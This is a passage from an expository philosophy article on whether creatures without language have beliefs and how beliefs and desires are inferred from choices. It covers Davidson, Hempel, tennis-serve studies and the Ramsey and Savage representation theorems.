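but the case against it needs some care. A duck that lands beside a wooden decoy has made a mistake, whether or not it can think about mistakes. Davidson could reply that the duck has only responded to a shape, since he held that an animal may discriminate, learn and generalise without believing anything. But he would then need a reason, other than the premise itself, for refusing to call the duck's state a belief.

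Roskies argues that the premises look true only because "concept of belief" can mean different things. In a demanding sense, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. Most psychologists think children develop this understanding at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So the second premise is false if "concept of belief" is meant in the demanding sense.

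In a less demanding sense, a creature has the concept if it grasps that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks that infants grasp this long before they can talk. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed a toy to infants as young as five months, put it behind a screen and added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies takes the longer looking as a sign of surprise, which would make the third premise false.

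Her point about young children is more secure. Looking times alone don't rule out that the infants expected two toys, saw one and changed their expectation without noticing that they had been wrong. But this reply creates a problem for Davidson, because it describes infants who had a false expectation about some toys without having a concept of belief.

### No beliefs, or none that anyone can confirm?

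On a milder reading, Davidson shows only that nobody could confirm that a creature without language has beliefs. Malcolm's dog might think that the cat is up the oak, but its behaviour would fit too many other explanations for us to be sure. This reading suits the tone of the 1982 essay, since Davidson puts "argument" in quotation marks and says where the argument has a gap.

The milder reading is closer to what Davidson established than to what he set out to establish, and his texts make it hard to attribute to him. *Thought and Talk* considers whether poor evidence is the only objection to ascribing thoughts to creatures without language, and Davidson says he does not think it is. In the later essay he writes that we can go on explaining animals' behaviour by propositional attitudes while recognising that the animals "do not actually have" them.

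The difference between having no beliefs and having beliefs that nobody can identify is smaller for Davidson than for most people. Someone who thinks beliefs can go undetected, as diseases can, may say that the dog has a belief nobody will ever discover. If a creature believes exactly what the best interpreter would say it believes, the dog cannot have such a belief.

### Beliefs before words

Other philosophers have started with beliefs and goals and used them to explain how words get their meaning. The best-known account is Paul Grice's. In 1957 he proposed that a speaker means something by a sound if she makes it intending to produce some effect in a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

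*Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (Bar-On, 2019) retells a story that Grice used to show how meaning might have begun. A creature, X, deliberately makes the yelp it would make involuntarily if it were in pain, so that another creature, Y, will think it is in pain. Several stages later, X uses signals that have no natural connection with what it wants to communicate, and Y has to work out what X intends. A group might then settle on shared signals. In this story, X has beliefs and intentions before any sound has a meaning.

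Davidson objected that nobody could ascribe the detailed intentions Grice describes to X without interpreting X's speech. The worry is fair, because X has to intend that Y recognise X's intention that Y believe something, and it is hard to think what a wordless creature could do to show all of that. Bar-On agrees that Grice puts very language-like thought before language. But she is also dissatisfied with Davidson's view that we have no vocabulary for the steps between creatures with no thought and creatures with it. She suggests beginning with the expressive signals that animals and infants use. Gauker (2026) also looks for a foundation simpler than full propositional thought, and argues that basic linguistic communication can rest on thinking in images.

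Simple beliefs don't depend on whether Grice's account of meaning works. Jonathan Bennett's *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) starts with the beliefs and goals of creatures without language and tries to build an account of meaning from them. In *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, Bennett (1985) complained that Davidson was trying to make "bricks without straw" because he had not attended to Grice or the philosopher David Lewis.

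Davidson credits Bennett with stressing that we successfully explain animal behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires, and that we have no general and practical alternative. Davidson replies that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain the path of one by saying that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed that turning left would help. This might be the best explanation available to that person, but it would be wrong, because the desire and the belief belonged to the people who built the missile. Davidson admits, however, that animals behave far more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain their behavior. Given these differences, the missile example shows that an explanation of this kind can be mistaken, but gives little reason to think that it is mistaken about dogs.

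Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire together, without mentioning words. Someone believes a thing if they are inclined to do what would generally get them what they want, supposing that this belief and their other beliefs were true. Someone desires a thing if they are inclined to do what would generally make it happen, supposing that their beliefs were true. But many pairs of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Malcolm's dog may want to catch the cat and think the cat is up the oak, or it may want to avoid the cat and think the cat is somewhere else.

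Stalnaker therefore added a causal condition. Under normal conditions, a creature must have its beliefs *because* the world is a certain way. The dog saw the cat run toward the oak and did not see it swerve, which could easily have caused it to believe that the cat was up the oak. Nothing it saw would normally cause it to believe that the cat was somewhere else. Beliefs can still be false, since conditions are not always normal. Davidson similarly said that our simplest thoughts are about whatever regularly causes them, though he applied this only to creatures that communicate.

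### Reading beliefs from action

Psychologists often test for beliefs by looking for false ones. A chimpanzee that walks to where the food is may have a belief about the food or may only be responding to it. If it walks confidently to where the food used to be, it is less likely to be only responding to the food.

The classic experiment tests whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. His mother moves it to another cupboard, and the children have to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. (A later version with dolls called Sally and Anne is better known.) Younger children tend to choose the cupboard where the chocolate really is. Some psychologists think that these children know what Maxi believes but struggle with the language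 of the task, or can't stop themselves from pointing at the chocolate.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon avoided both difficulties by measuring how long 15-month-old infants looked at a scene. A woman hid a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach into the box where she had hidden it.

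In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as the apes watched films in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The costumed figure ran away while the man was gone. When the man came back with a stick, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. The figure was no longer in either haystack, so the apes could not have been looking at its real location.

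These results do not prove that infants or apes think about beliefs. Both may just expect people to look for things where those people last saw them. The infants may also have looked longer because the combination of woman, toy and box was unfamiliar. Several laboratories repeated experiments of this kind with infants and toddlers and did not get the original results.

The dispute over whether infants and apes can work out what others believe matters for Davidson's premises, but less for his thesis, which is about whether we can work out what infants and apes themselves believe. An infant who expects people to look for a toy where they last saw it still expects something, and researchers could discover this without interpreting a word she said. To deny that this expectation could be a belief, Davidson would have to rely on his claim that belief requires the concept of belief.

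Hempel's thesis still seems to apply to the experiments, because to predict what someone will do, the experimenters also need to know what that person wants. Roskies mentions another example, a 2000 study by Brian Hare and colleagues of chimpanzees competing for food. A lower-ranking chimpanzee would approach food near a dominant male only if the male could not see the food.

| Experiment | What the subjects do | Goals taken as known |
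|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and Perner | say where Maxi will look | Maxi wants the chocolate, and the children want to answer correctly |
| Onishi and Baillargeon | look longer at one reach than another | the woman wants the toy |
| Krupenye and colleagues | look first at one haystack | the man wants to find the figure |
| Hare and colleagues | approach food or stay away | the chimpanzee wants the food and wants to avoid trouble |

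The researchers had good grounds for these assumptions. Onishi and Baillargeon, for example, first let the infants see the woman reach into the box where she had hidden the toy. But if an infant thought that the woman was trying to avoid the toy, the infant's longer looking would have to mean something else. In Wynn's experiment with the screen, nobody is trying to get anything. The experiment relies on the assumption that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

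### How much can behaviour distinguish?

This method identifies beliefs only coarsely. The woman in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment would reach for the same place whether she believed that the toy was in the green box, in the box on the left, or in the box where she put it. The experimenters could distinguish some of these beliefs by swapping the boxes. In general, behaviour can help to distinguish two beliefs if they would lead to different actions in some situation that we can arrange.

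Some beliefs are much harder to tell apart. Davidson asked how a creature without speech could show that it had a general thought rather than a series of particular ones, or that it hoped everyone was loved by someone. He also mentioned conditional thoughts, which are easier to test because an animal can learn that food follows a light only when a bell has rung. But it is harder to say whether the animal thinks "if the bell rings, the light means food" or has just learned to respond to the bell and the light together.

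This concedes part of Davidson's point, but coarse beliefs are still beliefs. Roskies asks whether even human beliefs always have definite content. A neighbour who sees the cat run up a tree may have no answer when asked whether he thought of the tree as an oak, as the tree by the fence or just as that tree, but nobody would conclude that he had no belief about where the cat went.

Stalnaker's account makes belief inherently coarse, because it identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. This works well for beliefs about cats and trees but is awkward for mathematics. Fermat's last theorem is true in every possible situation, and so is the claim that two and two make four, so anyone who believes the second would seem to believe the first. Stalnaker answered that mathematical ignorance is often ignorance about what sentences express. He had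 set out to explain belief without language, but he brought language back in to handle the example Davidson had used.

Symbols may also help creatures to have such thoughts. Roskies describes a 1997 study in which chimpanzees had to classify relations between objects as well as the objects themselves. For instance, a pair of matching cups is like a pair of matching shoes because both pairs match. Chimpanzees without special training failed to learn this, but those that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded. If an observer finds no sign of such a thought in an untrained chimpanzee, the reason may be that the chimpanzee doesn't have it.

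## Hempel's argument that belief and goal attributions are tested in pairs

Researchers could infer what infants and chimpanzees expected only because they already had a good idea of what someone wanted. Hempel's argument explains why they needed this, and it applies equally to adults who can talk. It starts from the premise, illustrated by Henry's galoshes and his glass of water, that no claim about a person's beliefs, or about their goals, implies a specific action by itself. To conclude that behaviour tests such claims only in pairs, Hempel also needs the unstated premise that behaviour tests a claim only by matching, or failing to match, what the claim implies.

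Even a belief that seems to lead to action whatever a person wants does so only in combination with the person's goals. For instance, we expect anyone who believes that the building is on fire to leave it because nearly everyone wants to live and has no reason to stay, but a firefighter with the same belief may go in.

### How a known goal puts a bound on a belief

Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. On a scale of how much she minds things, carrying it rates 1 and getting wet rates 10. If she thinks the probability of rain is *p*, going without the umbrella has an expected rating of 10*p*, so carrying it is the better choice if 10*p* is more than 1. So if she carries it, and she does what best serves her goals, she must think the probability of rain is at least 0.1. If getting wet rates only 2, carrying the umbrella shows that she thinks the probability is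 at least 0.5.

Each choice gives only a bound, but an observer can narrow the range by watching her choose when the stakes differ. Suppose the forecast is the same on four mornings, but she wears different clothes, some of which she minds getting wet more than others.

| Cost of getting wet | What she does | Her probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | carries the umbrella | at least 0.1 |
| 2 | leaves it at home | at most 0.5 |
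| 4 | carries the umbrella | at least 0.25 |
| 3 | leaves it at home | at most 0.33 |

Together, the four choices put her probability between 0.25 and 0.33, assuming she has the same belief every morning. If she is a pessimist who expects rain whenever she wears her best coat, the observer can't combine the rows.

Conversely, if the observer knows that she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, her carrying the umbrella shows that she minds getting wet at least three and a third times as much as carrying it.

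If the observer knows neither number, her carrying the umbrella shows only that the probability multiplied by the loss from getting wet is at least 1. This rules out the combination of a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 10, since she would then expect to lose only 0.5 by leaving the umbrella at home. But it doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. Her probability could still be 0.05 if the loss is 30, and the loss could still be 10 if her probability is 0.4.

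### Where the known goal comes from

Hempel replied to the sceptic who thinks nobody can find out what anyone believes or wants that we often already know one of the two. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, recalls an example from the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia". Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches where she goes. Holmes knows that she wants to keep the photograph, and he has just made her believe that it is in danger. He can therefore infer that she believes the photograph is in the place she runs to.

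Hempel's own example, the man whose goal is to tell the truth, works the same way. If someone asks him whether a bridge is safe, saying "yes" serves his goal only if he believes it is. Asking him is much more convenient than watching people with umbrellas, because the observer can use the same goal for any question and doesn't have to work out what the man stands to gain or lose each time. But the man's goal of telling the truth has to outweigh his other goals, such as sparing someone's feelings. He and the observer also have to understand the question the same way.

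The observer can test whether the man is honest by asking him about things on which the observer already knows his beliefs, such as which door he just came in through. The observer then uses a known belief to test a claim about a goal, and can use that goal to find out other beliefs. But a man who lies only when he benefits from it would pass this test. The observer also knows what the man believes about the door only by assuming that people usually remember what they did a moment ago.

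So Hempel's reply explains how someone who knows a little about a person can learn more, but it doesn't explain how to find the person's beliefs and goals when neither is known. Frank Ramsey solved this harder problem in 1926 for choices among gambles.

### The assumption of rationality

The umbrella example also assumed that the commuter does what best serves her goals, given her beliefs. Hempel saw that all such tests rely on this assumption. To find out whether a man wants something, we check whether he does what he believes gives him the best chance of getting it. If he doesn't, he may not want it, he may have beliefs we don't know about, or he may be acting irrationally.

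Hempel wanted "he was a rational agent" to be a factual claim that helps explain what a man does. But if observers always respond to a seemingly irrational action by changing their minds about the agent's beliefs or goals, no action could count against the claim, and it would be a convention about how to use the words "belief" and "goal".

Hempel agreed that observers often respond in this way, but he described three kinds of case in which they might do better to give up the assumption of rationality instead:

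- The agent overlooks something she believes. The commuter heard the forecast at breakfast, but it doesn't cross her mind as she leaves.
- She overlooks part of what she wants. She is thinking about her train and forgets that she is wearing suede shoes.
- She considers everything relevant but makes a mistake in her reasoning.

Hempel thought such lapses were especially likely when people are tired, upset or short of time. We can also have good evidence that one has happened. If the commuter rushes out late without her umbrella and groans "I knew it would rain" at the first drop, we have some reason to think we were right about her beliefs and goals.

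Hempel also considered treating the rational agent as an idealisation, like the ideal gas of physics. No real gas obeys the ideal gas laws exactly, but many come close. But a physicist can say what the pressure of a gas is, whereas it is unclear what belongs to the complete set of someone's beliefs, such as whether it includes every sentence that she would accept after enough questions and arguments. Hempel thought the idea of acting optimally on *all* of one's beliefs and goals was too obscure to use. He suggested a more modest model, the "consciously rational agent", who acts rationally in the light of the beliefs and goals that she consciously takes into account.

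This model makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also makes behaviour less informative. A commuter who forgot the forecast may still be consciously rational, since leaving her umbrella at home made sense given what she had in mind. An observer using the model can therefore infer only what she was considering as she left, which may differ from what she would have said if asked about the weather.

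### Davidson's objection

In his 1976 essay "Hempel on Explaining Action", Davidson argued that the assumption of rationality has little empirical content. Hempel treats rationality as a trait that people can have at one time and lack at another. But people who lack the trait still act for reasons, and we can't call their reasons bad until we know what they are. So we must be able to explain people's actions by their reasons before we can decide whether they have the trait.

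Hempel could say instead that a person is rational at a given moment with respect to a particular belief and desire. Davidson doubted that anyone could test this claim except by seeing whether the person acts on that belief and desire. He agreed that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons, but thought nobody could state in advance when this would happen. In his view, an explanation depends almost entirely on the attributions of belief and desire. If we explain President Ford's compromise on an energy bill by his wish to please voters, we learn a lot about what to expect from Ford but almost nothing about what to expect from people in general.

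Davidson had reached this view through experiments. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had offered people wagers and calculated how much they valued various sums of money, assuming that the participants knew the true odds. Other experimenters had used the same sort of wager to calculate what odds people had in mind, assuming that the value of money to them was proportional to the amount. Neither group had tested its assumption, and the same choices could support either set of results.

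Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman seemed to find a clearer failure of rationality. They offered people in Jerusalem two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Almost everyone chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A: an even chance of $1,000 or nothing | B: $400 for certain | B |
| II | C: a 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 | D: a 1 in 5 chance of $400 | C |

If winning nothing is worth 0, someone who chooses B over A must value $400 at more than half the value of $1,000. For someone who chooses C over D, a tenth of the value of $1,000 must exceed a fifth of the value of $400, so $400 must be worth less than half as much as $1,000. No single set of values fits both choices.

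But Tversky pointed out that winning nothing may be worse in A than in C, because a person who takes A has passed up a sure $400. Suppose that $1,000 is worth 10, $400 is worth 4, and winning nothing in A is worth −3. Then A is worth 3.5, which is less than B's 4, and C is worth 1, which is more than D's 0.8, so both choices are rational. Tversky concluded that without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms".

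The words "without any constraints" matter because the assumption of rationality has consequences only when something limits how an observer may describe people's goals. For example, if people avoid A because they would regret losing a sure $400, they should be more willing to take A when the alternative is another gamble. An observer who keeps the same account of people's goals from one choice to the next can then discover that the account is wrong.

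Davidson's experiment with Merrill Carlsmith raised a different difficulty. In each of several sessions, people chose between every pair of options in the same small set. The options were too complicated for anyone to remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any payoff until the end. At first, people often chose in circles, taking *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. The circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent, although nobody had learned anything about the results of their choices.

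Davidson and Carlsmith then combined each person's choices from all the sessions and took the option chosen more often in each pair as the one the person really preferred. Almost no circles remained. People might have been inconsistent at first and then become consistent, or they might have had consistent preferences all along and sometimes failed to act on them. Davidson thought that we naturally prefer the second description and treat the early circles as slips. He took this to show how easily an observer can find a rational pattern in people's choices.

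He doubted that we have a clear idea of what would show decision theory to be false, though he did not say that people are rational by definition. He compared decision theory with the theory of length. If one rod could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would not know what it meant to give any of them a length in centimetres. So if our measurements gave that result, we would look hard for a mistake in them.

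Davidson is right that an observer who is free to change both the beliefs and the goals they attribute to someone can make almost any single action look rational. His reply to Hempel's example of the forgetful commuter is weaker. If we have good independent evidence of what she believes and wants, forgetting her umbrella is a better explanation than a secret liking for rain.

### How much rationality does a test need?

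Cherniak thinks philosophers have gone wrong by considering only perfect rationality. An ideally rational agent would do everything that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. No human could, because some of the necessary reasoning is too hard. If an agent's success depended on whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, for example, the agent would have to solve a problem that generations of mathematicians have failed to solve. But if we required no rationality at all, knowing someone's beliefs and desires would not help us predict anything. A man could believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, know that he is standing below the dam and want to live, and still be no more likely to run than to sit down.

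Cherniak therefore proposes a condition of *minimal rationality*, under which an agent with certain beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given them. He adds that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions, since otherwise something that moved at random would eventually satisfy the condition for any beliefs. Psychology can make this vague condition more precise. People are more likely to draw easy conclusions than hard ones, and to connect two beliefs if they have both in mind at once. This also explains how someone's choices could form a circle, since the relevant preferences may never come to mind together. Cherniak says that Davidson's requirement that preferences never form a circle "seems to be just false".

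Minimal rationality is enough for Hempel's tests, but it weakens the evidence. The commuter who loses 10 by getting wet might do what suits her best on only nine mornings out of ten. She would then carry her umbrella 90% of the time if she thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if she thinks it is 0.05. Seeing her carry it once no longer rules out 0.05, but is nine times as likely if her probability is 0.3. If her mistakes on different mornings are independent, seeing her carry it on two mornings is 81 times as likely. But if she leaves the umbrella in her bag from one week to the next, seeing her carry it for a month may be no better evidence than seeing her carry it once.

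The observer also needs the right account of how people go wrong. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, argues that someone's beliefs and desires can explain an action without presenting the person as rational at all, as long as we can understand how those attitudes led to it. In one of his examples, from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the proportion of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Grüne-Yanoff thinks most mothers simply copied the women around them.

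An observer who assumed that each mother did what best served her goals would have to conclude either that the mother saw no danger in not breastfeeding or that she did not care enough about her baby's survival. If Grüne-Yanoff is right, neither conclusion follows. The example is inconclusive, because he only presumes that villagers could have noticed the difference in deaths between villages, and they may have believed that breastfeeding made no difference. But it shows that an observer who is wrong about how people decide can reach false conclusions about what they believe or want.

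### What tennis players believe about their serves

Sport looks well suited to Hempel's method because players' goals seem obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour. They give professional tennis as a case in which researchers can identify beliefs because they can reasonably assume that the server wants to win.

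The study they describe is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024). It uses records of 548,302 serves from 3,587 professional matches played between 1970 and 2018. Its main analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Federer, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves per pairing. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. To choose well, he needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does.

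The researchers estimated these chances from actual results. They then estimated which beliefs about the chances would make sense of a server's choices of direction, allowing for small random disturbances. A server who keeps varying his direction and cares only about winning must think the directions are about equally good. The actual results suggested that they often were not, so the inferred beliefs had to differ from the facts.

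Even with a known goal, recovering the beliefs required strong assumptions about them. The model distinguishes 298 situations, depending on the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and where the server aimed his last two first serves. In each situation, a server could have beliefs about two probabilities for each of three directions, or 1,788 beliefs in all. But the frequencies with which he chooses each direction give only two independent numbers per situation, or 596 in all. The researchers therefore described the beliefs with a formula that has 32 adjustable numbers. They fitted the beliefs to the results of the serves as well as to the server's choices, which keeps the beliefs fairly close to the truth. Davidson's interpreter does something similar when he assumes that a speaker is mostly right.

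Anderson and colleagues tried three versions of the goal: winning the current serve, winning the current point, and winning the whole service game, which takes at least four points and a lead of two. For some of the players, the table shows the share of service games they won and the share they would expect to win if they held the beliefs inferred under each goal.

| Server and receiver | Actually won | Goal: win the serve | Goal: win the point | Goal: win the game |
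|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 75.7% |

The same serves imply different beliefs depending on which goal we assume Nadal had. If he was trying to win each point, he had a fairly accurate idea of how often he beat Federer on his own serve. If he was planning for the whole game, he was much too pessimistic about this.

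The goal of winning the point fitted best for four of the ten pairings, winning the serve for three, and winning the game for one. For the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves fitted better than any of these goals. So the goal was less certain than "he wants to win" suggests. Still, a player who wants to win the game may think only one point ahead, since winning a point nearly always helps.

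Anderson and colleagues calculated that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better serve directions, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted. They attribute such missed opportunities mainly to players' false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not to an inability to choose well. But their model allows for only one kind of irrationality, random disturbances that are independent from serve to serve. If a player knew that an opponent had a weak backhand but regularly failed to use this knowledge under pressure, his failure would tend to appear in the model as a false belief.

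Players may also want something other than to win. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same source to study how much risk servers take. A hard serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Dupuy assumed that players choose perfectly, given their real chances, and let them value a point won in a rally differently from a point won with the serve alone. He found that 119 of 151 players put extra weight on winning rallies, and for 76 of them the result was statistically significant. He estimated that this preference lowers a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and the player's expected prize money at a tournament like the US Open by about $33,000.

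Anderson and colleagues hold the goal fixed and find mistaken beliefs, while Dupuy holds the beliefs fixed and finds an additional goal. The two studies don't contradict each other, since the first is about direction and the second is about risk. But a player who overestimated his chance of missing would also serve cautiously, and Dupuy would interpret this as a love of rallies. A player who loved rallies might also aim where the receiver could reach the ball, and Anderson and colleagues would interpret this as a false belief.

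Hempel said that a researcher needs independent evidence to decide between such explanations. Dupuy points out that players often talk about enjoying the game and that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies from the back of the court. The remarks support his view, but the training time is harder to interpret, because players may enjoy rallies or may believe that practising them is the best way to win.

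Researchers could also ask players what they are trying to do and rely on their honesty. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players said where they were aiming. Their stated targets were riskier than the best ones the researchers could calculate for them, but their serves tended to centre on a safer spot, much closer to the best target. The researchers concluded that the players did not fully pursue their stated targets. But the players may have meant what they said and regularly missed on the safe side.

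## Working out degrees of belief and desires together from choices

Davidson became interested in measuring beliefs and desires together when he read about the bets that Mosteller and Nogee had offered people. A man might be equally happy with $40 or with a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. An experimenter who assumes that he gives heads a probability of 1/2 will conclude that he values $40 half as much as $100. One who assumes instead that he values $40 exactly 40% as much as $100 will conclude that he gives heads a probability of only 0.4.

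When Davidson came across the experiment, nobody working on the subject seemed to know how to begin without one of these assumptions. He partly blamed John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, which took probabilities as given. Mosteller and Nogee said in a footnote that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930 at 26, had written something relevant. They had apparently not read it, but Davidson did and found that Ramsey had solved the problem in 1926.

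### Expected utility

Both calculations about the coin rely on the same rule. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes (how much the agent wants each one), with each outcome weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. If *f* is an option, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states the world might be in, and *f*(*s*) is what the agent gets from *f* in state *s*, then

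EU(*f*) = *p*(*s*₁)*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *p*(*s*₂)*u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + …

An agent who maximises expected utility never chooses an option if another available option has higher expected utility. The utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the man's utility for $0 at 0 and for $100 at 100. The expected utility of his ticket is then 100 times his probability of heads. He would be equally happy with $40, so his utility for $40 must equal that amount, but the observer knows neither his probability of heads nor his utility for $40.

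### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's solution was to find out how likely the man thinks heads is before asking how much he values any sum of money. If the man is offered a choice between a ticket that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails, and he doesn't mind which he gets, he must think heads and tails are equally likely.

This works for any two prizes *A* and *B*, provided that he prefers one of them. Suppose he is indifferent between getting *A* on heads and *B* on tails, and getting *B* on heads and *A* on tails. If *p* is his probability of heads, then

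*p* *u*(*A*) + (1 − *p*)*u*(*B*) = *p* *u*(*B*) + (1 − *p*)*u*(*A*),

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)) = 0. The prizes differ in utility, so *p* must be 1/2. The observer doesn't need to know how much better *A* is than *B*. If the man had preferred to win on tails, his probability of heads would have been below 1/2, and the observer would have had to look for another event.

Once the observer knows that the man considers heads and tails equally likely, the observer can measure how much the man wants various sums of money by asking what he would accept in place of different bets on the coin.

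| Ticket | Sum he finds equally good | Utility of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| $100 on heads, nothing on tails | $40 | 50 |
| $40 on heads, nothing on tails | $18 | 25 |
| $100 on heads, $40 on tails | $67 | 75 |

Each utility is halfway between those of the two prizes on the ticket, and the observer can make the scale as fine as he likes by continuing to halve the gaps.

An observer can then use the scale to measure the man's other beliefs. Suppose he is indifferent between $18 and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. The ticket's expected utility is 100 times his probability of rain, and $18 has a utility of 25, so his probability of rain is 0.25. If the observer had assumed that utility is proportional to money, they would have put it at 0.18.

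The observer can check these numbers against choices the man has not yet been asked to make. A ticket that pays $40 if it rains should have an expected utility of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and so should a ticket that pays $18 on heads, since 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The man should therefore be indifferent between the two tickets.

Ramsey compared tickets with other tickets. If the man is indifferent between a ticket for *A* on heads and *D* on tails and a ticket for *B* on heads and *C* on tails, then *A* exceeds *B* in utility by as much as *C* exceeds *D*. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, traces the proof to Hölder's theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers can represent quantities such as length. Equal differences in utility are used like equal rods laid end to end to measure length. Bradley considers Ramsey's solution to the problem of measuring partial belief unsurpassed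 in many ways.

The method works only if the man's preferences meet several demanding conditions. He must be able to compare any two options, and if he prefers one to a second and the second to a third, he must prefer the first to the third. The results must be the same whichever even event the observer uses. For every ticket, there must be a prize he finds equally good, and no prize can be infinitely better than another.

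Ramsey also required the even event to be *ethically neutral*, meaning that the man doesn't care in itself whether it happens. If he simply enjoys seeing heads, his choice isn't affected, because the enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of both tickets. But if heads would change what $100 is worth to him, we can no longer tell from his choice what he thinks of the odds. Philosophers have often questioned ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a theorem in Ramsey's style that does not use it.

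Davidson tried the method with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They replaced the coin with a die that had one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, so that nobody would favour one side. Davidson recalled that they were happy when the theory came out "more or less true over a very limited set of alternatives". When it didn't, they had many possible excuses. For instance, someone who has just watched five throws may no longer give the sixth the probability he gave the first. Ramsey had not expected much precision. He left some details of the theory unfinished because he thought completing them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

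### What Savage added

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known *representation theorem* of this kind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the typical form: if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function (unique apart from its zero and unit) for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

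Savage started from preferences among *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He got probabilities by asking which events the agent would rather bet on, without needing a coin that the agent already treats as even. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely.

This puts events in order but does not give them numbers. Suppose a person can divide the possible states into a thousand events that he finds equally likely. If he would rather bet on rain than on any 250 of them together, but would rather bet on any 251 of them together than on rain, his probability of rain is between 0.250 and 0.251. Savage's conditions guarantee that the person can make ever finer divisions, which is why Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states.

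Two of the other conditions matter most for finding out beliefs. The first is that the agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The second is that if he prefers one outcome to another, he still prefers it when he supposes that a particular event has happened, unless that event makes no difference to any of his choices. Both are plausible for small bets on dice, but it is easy to think of people who break them. A less obvious problem is that even if an agent meets both conditions, that may not be enough to find out his beliefs.

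### When an event changes what the prize is worth

The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in letters to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) develops Aumann's example at length. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances and asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets. But his life will be very different if she dies.

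Suppose that her death would make him more cautious with money. If she lives, his utility for a sum of money equals the number of dollars, and if she dies, it equals the square root of that number. He thinks the operation has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and a 0.1 chance of succeeding in under an hour. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on the quick success, with an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, than on her death, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An observer who judged his beliefs by his bets would conclude that he thinks the quick success both more and less likely than her death.

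This observer at least knows that something has gone wrong, because Mr Smith has broken one of Savage's conditions. The problem is worse if his bets look orderly. Suppose that if she died, he would go on with his life but enjoy everything half as much, so each dollar would be worth half as much to him as if she lived. The table compares this Mr Smith, who thinks she has a one in three chance of surviving, with one who thinks her chances are even and values money the same either way.

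| Probability that she lives | Probability that she dies | Utility of $1 if she lives | Utility of $1 if she dies | Expected utility of winning $*x* if she lives and $*y* if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | (*x* + *y*)/2 |
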